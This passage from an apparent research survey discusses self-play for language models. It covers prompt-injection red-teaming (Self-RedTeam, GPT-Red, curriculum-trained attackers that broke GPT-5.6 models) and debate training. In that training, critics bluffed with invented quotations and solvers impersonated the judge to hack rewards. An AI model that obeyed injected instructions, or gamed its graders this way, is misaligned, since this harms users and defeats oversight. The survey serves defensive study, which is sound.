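The agents that kept practising against fixed players did best against every outside opponent but near the worst against other trained agents. The two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, are the fairest outside test because no agent had practised against them. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained mostly against copies of themselves learn to beat opponents that play like them, while varied practice prepares agents for unfamiliar play.

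The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Each recipe used only one random seed, and the agents in each row are snapshots of a single training run, so the difference could be partly due to chance. If the pattern holds, though, a model that plays well against copies of itself could still do poorly against ordinary outside opponents. None of the outside opponents in the experiment had trained to beat the model, so even the best row is weak evidence of its worst-case loss.

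### Narrow play without self-play

The language models in these card games had weaknesses of their own. In Exploding Kittens, a player under attack can pass the attack back with two extra turns added. The prompt included this rule word for word, yet Qwen3-30B used it in 0.6% of its attacks and Gemma in 3.7%, compared with 32% for the trained agents and about 6% for a player moving at random. In Liar's Poker, GPT-4.1 and o3 bid by fixed calculations and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Neither study had trained these language models by self-play on the game.

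In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) isolated one possible cause of such narrow play. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the best moves, calculated by an exact solver, for positions from random games of tic-tac-toe and three variants. The model never trained by playing itself.

One version of the training data listed a single best move for each position, and the other listed every move tied for best. The researchers then asked each model for eight moves in each of 200 positions per game, half of them new, and measured how much the answers varied.

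Training on single moves improved accuracy, but the model often chose the same move every time, even when others were just as good. This happened most when it wrote out its reasoning first. Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety, and when the model reasoned, its accuracy on the practised positions was similar. Reasoning also narrowed the model's choices before any fine-tuning, often without making them more accurate.

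Always choosing the same good move is harmless in tic-tac-toe but exploitable in poker. It could also limit later self-play, because a model that starts with only a few habitual moves will generate a narrow set of games. So if researchers observe narrow coverage after self-play, it may have begun with imitation.

Brittle play can have other causes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial language models pairs of equivalent chess positions, much as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had done with Leela Chess Zero. In one test, they rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees, which should not change who is winning.

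No model gave similar scores to both positions in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, even though scores up to three pawns apart counted as similar. The models did better when one position was the left-right mirror image of the other. GPT-5.1, for instance, was consistent on 73% of mirrored pairs but only about 3% of rotated ones.

Many of these failures seem to have come from misreading the board. The models refused to score 1,367 rotated positions, almost always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases they reported that one side had more than one king, though each side had exactly one in every position. Rotation changes the order of the whole line of text that describes the board, while mirroring changes only the order within each row.

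These models date from late 2025, and five of the six answered without extended reasoning, so error rates may be much lower today. Their developers have not fully disclosed how they trained them, so Hu and colleagues cannot rule out self-play. But self-play is unlikely to have made a model see a second king. A language model can misjudge an unfamiliar position because it has misread the text, an error KataGo could not have made because its network receives the board directly.

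## Attackers and defenders trained together

Researchers who train language models for safety routinely train opponents to beat those models, because people attack models once they are deployed. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to help with something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow those instead of the user's. The usual target of prompt injection is an agent, a model that can browse, send messages or run programs.

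Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems before others do. Red-teaming becomes self-play when attacker and defender train together. One model writes inputs meant to make another misbehave, and training updates both. The second model is rewarded for resisting while still doing its task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could win by refusing everything.

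Unlike the proposer in Absolute Zero, a red-teaming attacker gets the highest reward for an input that makes the defender fail every time. This form of self-play therefore comes closer to training on worst-case loss than the others used for language models. Its main limit is that the defender is penalized only for failures the attacker finds.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets*, Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from one of 26,000 prompts, half of which are harmful requests and half innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. The attacker rewrites the prompt, making a harmful request harder to recognise or an innocent one look suspicious. The same model then answers the rewritten prompt using the defender's instructions.

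The attacker and defender each reason before they write, and neither can see the other's reasoning. A separate grader model then judges whether the prompt and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses an innocent prompt. It loses reward if its rewriting turns an innocent request into a harmful one or the reverse.

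Liu and colleagues compared this with training only one side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfect against them, but did worse than the self-play defender against most attacks from other sources. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first four columns give the share of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded on four benchmarks, and the last gives the share of disguised innocent prompts that the model answered.

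| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Innocent prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Self-play helped on three of the four benchmarks but led to a few more refusals. Private reasoning had little effect on this model's refusals, but Llama-3.1-8B answered 94% of disguised innocent prompts with it and 53% without it.

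Attacks that adapt to the defender are a harder test. Liu and colleagues tried three automated methods on three sizes of Qwen model. Two methods build a single message, and self-play cut their success by 13% to 51%. The third, which spreads the attack over a conversation, still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases after self-play, down from 76% to 88%.

A likely reason is that a round of Self-RedTeam has only one message and one answer, so the training doesn't cover longer conversations. But the models failed against conversational attacks even more often before self-play, so the training left an existing weakness mostly in place.

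### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run. The training focused on prompt injection, both indirect, where the attack is in third-party material, and direct, where someone uses a chat message to try to override higher-priority instructions.

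A round of training for an indirect attack works like this:

1. The system picks an ordinary task, such as web research or coding, and one model from a collection of defenders.
2. It picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or part of a web page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It has a limited number of tries.
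4. It submits a final version. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within what a real outsider could do, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Training updates both.

The validity checks partly serve the same purpose as the rules of Go. Without them, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no outsider controls, and the defender would learn from situations that couldn't occur. Some false wins still get through. In the direct tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions, and the grader counted reasonable answers as violations.

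The tasks came mostly from OpenAI's existing training material and covered browsing, email and calendars, calls to outside software, coding and images. R-Zero's proposer, by contrast, chose its own topics and drifted towards a few of them. GPT-Red could narrow its methods of attack, but not the range of tasks in which it used them.

### One defender or many

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single defender, and the attacker often ended up using only a small class of attacks. The defender was learning too, which should in principle have made each old attack useless.

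The remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better by probing each for its weakness. In one test, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. This setup reverses AlphaStar's league, in which the main agents faced many attackers.

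Liu and colleagues report varied attacks even though they had only one defender. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender, which is a low standard. Its attacker also had to preserve the intent of thousands of different starting prompts, which probably forced some variety. OpenAI may have trained long enough to see a collapse that a shorter run would miss, although neither team tested this.

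Wallace and colleagues also checked for the rock-paper-scissors problem, in which a learner cycles through strategies without getting better overall. They took snapshots of an attacker and a defender at different stages of a smaller run and matched them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, old or new. An attacker that was only cycling would have lost its ability to beat old defenders. However, every snapshot came from the same run, so the test could not reveal a kind of attack that the whole run had missed.

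OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public competition, against 13% for the human competitors. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, according to the organiser, Gray Swan. Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to practise on the target, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without practice and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

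### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect, did not take part in this game. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. For GPT-5.6, this was closer to the fixed-attack training in Liu and colleagues' comparison than to full self-play, though the attacks were far better.

GPT-5.6 comes in a flagship version, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Wallace and colleagues tested resistance to indirect attacks in several ways.

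The researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training for use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Some grading errors make 100% unreachable, but the lowest score still suggests that many attacks succeeded.

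In another exercise, GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. After the researchers corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack that people had written for the competition.

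The gains on direct attacks were even larger. GPT-5.6 resisted 96% of attacks from one difficult class, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. OpenAI reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, with no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red trained less on attacks that involve images or other media, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that combines the last two, using jailbreaks spread over a conversation. Sol did about as well on it as its recent predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports the same for new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI treats this test as provisional, but robustness rose sharply against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had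 practised and hardly at all on this test, as we would expect if its training covered a narrow range of attacks.

### Why GPT-Red's low success rate is not a best-response test

The adversary that beat KataGo trained against the same finished system it was tested on. GPT-Red trained by attacking models up to GPT-5.5 and was later tested on GPT-5.6. It could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 after seeing the results, but it did not train further against that model.

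The figure of under 4% therefore resembles KataGo's results in the nine rounds of attack and defence, where each new version soon beat the attacker it had trained on but remained vulnerable once that attacker resumed training. A low success rate for an attacker the defender has already trained against is a necessary first step, but it is weak evidence of how the defender will do against the next attacker.

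The perfect score against human-written attacks has a similar limit, because nobody wrote those attacks with GPT-5.6 in mind. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much this matters by testing seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, attacks succeeded on 31% to 95%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against fixed attacks, at 0.5%, but adapted attacks succeeded on 65% of its tasks, even though OpenAI had trained it on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

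Published defences have failed in the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) raised attack success against twelve of these defences from nearly 0% to over 90% by letting the attacker adapt.

### A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6

In September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6 came out, a university team ran a test very similar to the KataGo one. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters to attack the frozen Luna and Terra. The attacker could send inputs and see the results, but not the targets' internal workings.

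Training directly against either model failed because the attacker never succeeded and so never earned a reward. Two existing training methods ended with a 0% attack success rate.

The solution, as in the attack on KataGo, was to start with a weaker target. The attacker trained first against GPT-5-nano, a small, older model, then against Luna and finally against Terra. Before moving to each new target, the researchers checked that the attacker already succeeded against it occasionally. The trained attacker broke Luna within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases and Terra in 45.0%. Single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

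The results depended heavily on the choice of steps. Starting from GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the result against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, in runs that stopped at Luna. Skipping Luna cut the result against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. So a failed best-response test against a language model may mean only that the attacker's training used the wrong steps.

The attacker practised only on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, but it was also tested on tasks from daily life and shopping. Against Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts in 58% of GitHub cases, 45% of daily-life cases and 32% of shopping cases. It had therefore learned something more general than tricks for the tasks it had practised on.

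An attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on Terra broke Sol in 2.9% of cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten attempts. They did not train an attacker on Sol, and one trained that way could probably break it more often. Against another model, Muse Spark 1.2, the same attacker's success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after further training on that model.

Without further training, the attacker also broke GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's next generation, in 47.3% of cases. Nobody appears to have published a study that involved training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that followed it.

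### Is this a blind spot, and did self-play cause it?

The results for Luna and Terra meet more of the conditions for a blind spot than anything else in language model self-play. The errors recur across many tasks, and an opponent far smaller than its target can produce them on demand. Once that small model exists, the attack doesn't require an expert. It is less clear how people would compare, because Yin and colleagues did not test any. Someone asked to do one job would probably ignore an unrelated order that turned up in a document, but people also fall for well-made frauds.

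Self-play is an unlikely cause. The attacker trained on Terra also beat several models from other developers, including Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. *BrowseSafe++* found that 28% of its tasks had a successful attack against all seven targets. A weakness this widespread probably comes from something language models share. One candidate is that models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so they have to learn which parts to obey.

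KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones may have come from self-play. Language models are already vulnerable to prompt injection before self-play, so it is more useful to ask how much of that weakness self-play removes.

### Outside tests in late 2026

OpenAI's measurements of how much GPT-5.6 improved differ from outsiders' measurements. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results published with the launch of a rival model. The benchmark uses attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

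On the same benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that Sol's failures cluster in certain scenarios, as one would expect from systematic errors.

The ranking of the three versions of GPT-5.6 also depends on who attacks them. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The columns use different tasks and numbers of attempts, so only the order within each column is informative.

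| Model | GPT-Red, average attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | Yin and colleagues' attacker, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.8% | 20.0% | 7.3% (not trained on Sol) |
| Terra | 3.3% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| Luna | 2.9% | 43.9% | 93.8% |

Luna looks the safest of the three against GPT-Red but is the weakest against both outside attackers. The differences in the first column are small and may be noise, but the test with GPT-Red did not show that Luna was much more vulnerable than Sol.

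OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, about 18 times fewer failures. Attacks from a newer Gray Swan selection of 1,810 succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a threefold improvement. The two measures are not directly comparable, and Gray Swan tested Astra with extra safeguards switched on. But Gray Swan's result is a real gain on attacks that people wrote, which GPT-5.6 had not shown over GPT-5.5.

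Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena, so human red-teaming seems close to exhausted. But Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in November that a team of AI agents, searching for attacks together and sharing notes, could still break even the most robust models tested, which included four versions of Gemini but none of OpenAI's models. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

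Unlike in most other tests, the attacker's goal in theirs was a random harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model can resist ordinary prompt injections by learning either to never obey orders from untrusted text or to spot orders that look harmful. Both rules reject harmful orders, so only harmless ones can distinguish them, just as only rings distinguish the two rules for capturing stones.

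Wallace and colleagues' examples of goals for indirect attacks are harmful, such as stealing data or deleting files. GPT-5.6 could therefore have learned the narrower rule from them, though its direct training also rewarded following the correct order of priority in harmless cases. Running Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios on GPT-5.6 would help show which rule it learned.

### Two readings of the evidence

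On the optimistic reading, training against varied opponents fixes weaknesses that training against a single copy leaves in place. Training against many defenders kept GPT-Red from settling on a few attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks even in a domain it had not trained on. GPT-5.6 had made no progress against conversational jailbreaks, but OpenAI reports that Astra did, against attackers that were held out of its training and differed considerably from those used in it. A developer who keeps adding kinds of attack may eventually cover enough of them for the model to learn the general rule.

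On a pessimistic reading, training closes only the gaps that this family of attackers finds. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and practised on GPT-5.5 and its relatives, so attacker and defenders may share blind spots, like two copies of KataGo that both evaluate a ring as safe. Luna's record fits this reading best. It resisted about 97% of GPT-Red's attempts and then lost to a 4-billion-parameter model from a different developer. However, that attacker had trained against Luna itself, so its success may reflect the extra practice more than its different origin.

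The evidence favours the pessimistic reading for Luna and, less strongly, for Terra. The question is still open for Sol and Astra. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeds against Sol 7.3% of the time, which is often enough for it to learn from its successes. If varied opponents have taught Sol the general rule, further training against Sol should raise that rate only slightly. If they have not, the rate should climb steeply, as it did against Muse Spark.

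## Debate between copies of a model

In red-teaming, a grader can usually tell whether an attack worked, for example by checking if private data left the system. But a judge may not be able to tell whether a long proof is valid or a large change to a program introduces a bug. Debate is a form of self-play for such cases, in which one copy of a model generates a critique of another copy's answer for the judge.

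### How a debate works

In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, a round of training goes like this:

1. Two copies of a model see a question, and each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The copies take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may know much less than they do, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to make its own victory more likely.

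After training, developers can skip the debate and simply use the model's answer.

One example in the proposal is a debate about where to go on holiday. The first copy suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, because each copy has a reason to mention anything that weakens the other's case.

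Irving and colleagues compare debate with self-play in Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, the first can reply to that, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score.

A debate, like a game of Go, follows one line through an enormous tree of possible replies. Suppose a copy claims to know how many primes there are below about a million. It must also give the count for each half of the range, and its opponent picks the half it disputes. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

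Real models don't play perfectly, and real judges make mistakes. The proposal therefore depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

The first test in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest program won on 88.9% of images. Both programs chose pixels by search and did no learning.

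The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but an opponent could steer it towards particular mistakes, with successful lies concentrated on 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark gap that would rule out an 8.

Irving and colleagues also worried that training could go in a cycle. Both copies might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Timbers and colleagues suspected similar forgetting in their copy of AlphaZero.

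### Arguments too complex to refute

A model may correctly judge its opponent's argument to be false and still be unable to refute it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses one form of this, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, and finding the false one could take more computation than either copy has. An earlier design, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives the honest side a winning strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, but debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. Prover-estimator debate keeps the exchange short by changing the opponent's task. One copy, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The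 prover then has to pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. The estimator can assign low probabilities without finding the flaw, and a prover that can't find the flaw either has no reliable way to show which probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against false arguments, using computation comparable to the prover's. However, the method also rejects some true arguments, namely those whose conclusion changes with tiny changes in the probabilities. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem.

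Proving that honest play wins a debate does not guarantee that training will produce honest play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator that both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only cause, but an experiment with models of this size cannot rule out that it is.

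### Errors that copies share

Irving and colleagues favoured using the same weights for both debaters, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But two copies of a model are also likely to overlook the same things.

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 (10%) wrong. A critic reads every answer, never objects to a correct one, and always convinces the judge when it finds an error. If the critic is an independent model that misses one error in five, 20 wrong answers get through and the error rate falls to 2%. If it is a copy of the first model and misses three in five, 60 get through and the error rate falls to 6%.

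Adding critics helps only if they miss different errors. A second independent critic that also misses one in five would reduce the 20 missed errors to about 4, but a second copy that overlooks the same 60 errors would catch nothing new. Training could then reinforce those errors because the judge rewards them as correct, much as R-Zero rewards a solver for agreeing with itself.

Models tend to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how plausible their errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept 37% to 68% of comparable errors of its own. The copy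 in the example above misses 60%, which is within that range.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models and found that those better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families. Having a model from a different family check the solutions had the greatest potential benefit.

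The critic's strength matters as well. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. But all three most easily spotted errors by the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, which couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. An independent critic that is much weaker than the solver may therefore be worse than a copy.

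These experiments measured how well models check answers, but didn't train them to win debates. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training made even small models much better at checking their own solutions. Training models to debate should have a similar effect if critics win by finding real errors, which depends on what convinces the judge.

### Early training on reading questions

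In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, whereas Irving and colleagues let each copy choose its own answer.

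The debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first trained to imitate debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. During self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and training favoured the one that led to higher confidence from the judge. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen.

Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

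Little of the benefit came from the debaters refuting each other. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge did just as well with one-turn debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other.

To test whether the models had merely learned one judge's quirks, the researchers gave the models' speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. They seem to have learned ways of arguing that work on more than one judge, although both judges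 are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

### Training with a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model as the grader. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the grader's errors. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly to show what was achievable.

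They compared three formats:

- **One turn:** the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Two turns:** the same model, in the role of critic, first argues against the solution.
- **Three turns:** the solver also replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The word limit for critiques and replies ranged from 50 to 150, depending on the run.

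In the one-turn format, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words.

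| Format | Normal judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Accuracy peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Exploited sooner |
| Two turns | Peaks at 74.7% and stays near it | More stable than one turn |
| Three turns | No advantage over two turns in early tests | Most stable, with accuracy close to two turns under the normal judge |

The run that rewarded correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. This figure is uncertain because the gap is less than five points. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep it stable, which could account for some of the delay before the model began to exploit the judge.

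### Bluffs, capital letters and word limits

The critics did not become more honest during training. Early on they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Some pointed out steps the solver had skipped, while others quibbled about the problem's wording, asking, for instance, whether the numbers had to be real.

With the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. They also used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. In the three-turn format, the solver replied in the same style and made accusations against the critic.

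The word limits were essential because the judge favoured long answers. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues believe debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a 150-word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The solver's answers stayed good even as the arguments about them got worse. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

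Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse as training continued. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

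A solver can improve even if the judge is often wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive three times as much reward on average, so training favours them. The solver would stop improving if the critic became equally convincing against correct and wrong solutions.

### Whether the critic needs training

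If an untrained critic helps as much as a trained one, the benefit comes mainly from having a second opinion rather than from self-play. The evidence is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than the one-turn format, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver.

A 2026 experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment suggests the opposite. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then selected the samples that scored best with the judge, to imitate the effect of training without training any models.

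Selecting solutions without a critic sometimes made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem in programming and formal proofs. But using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. Selection is also limited to critiques that the model already writes fairly often, whereas long training can produce new tactics, as Kenton and colleagues saw. But their comparison is preliminary, and Arcadia's result leaves open the possibility that debate works mainly by giving the judge a second opinion.

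### When debate helps a judge

Two studies that involved no training examined how judges respond to debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another could agree or disagree with it.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairs. Their macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, was 7 to 16 points higher, mostly because they rejected more wrong answers. Further replies added almost nothing, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.

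Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pair where debate did not help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It is unclear from this study which condition matters more, because it covered five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

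Elasky and colleagues also found that the critics erred mostly by failing to object to wrong answers, as one would expect of copies that share errors. The trained critics in the DeepMind experiment instead objected to almost everything. Rewarding critics for winning makes them less likely to stay silent about an error but more likely to invent one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human judges with language models on questions about lesser-known technologies. About half of the people in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with consultancy.

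The results for language models varied more than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Most of the commercial models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less to correct. In other tests, the researchers instructed the models to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. A model that keeps such a belief may just be following its instructions, so these results are not directly comparable with those of people who change their minds.

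In judging panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels of seven, they gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also differed in other ways, such as having assigned personas, but the result fits the evidence that copies are poor at correcting one another. Carro and colleagues suggest that this conformity may explain why discussion helped only the mixed panels. The researchers do not establish why people learned more from the debates themselves.

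### A flaw in the judge or in the debaters

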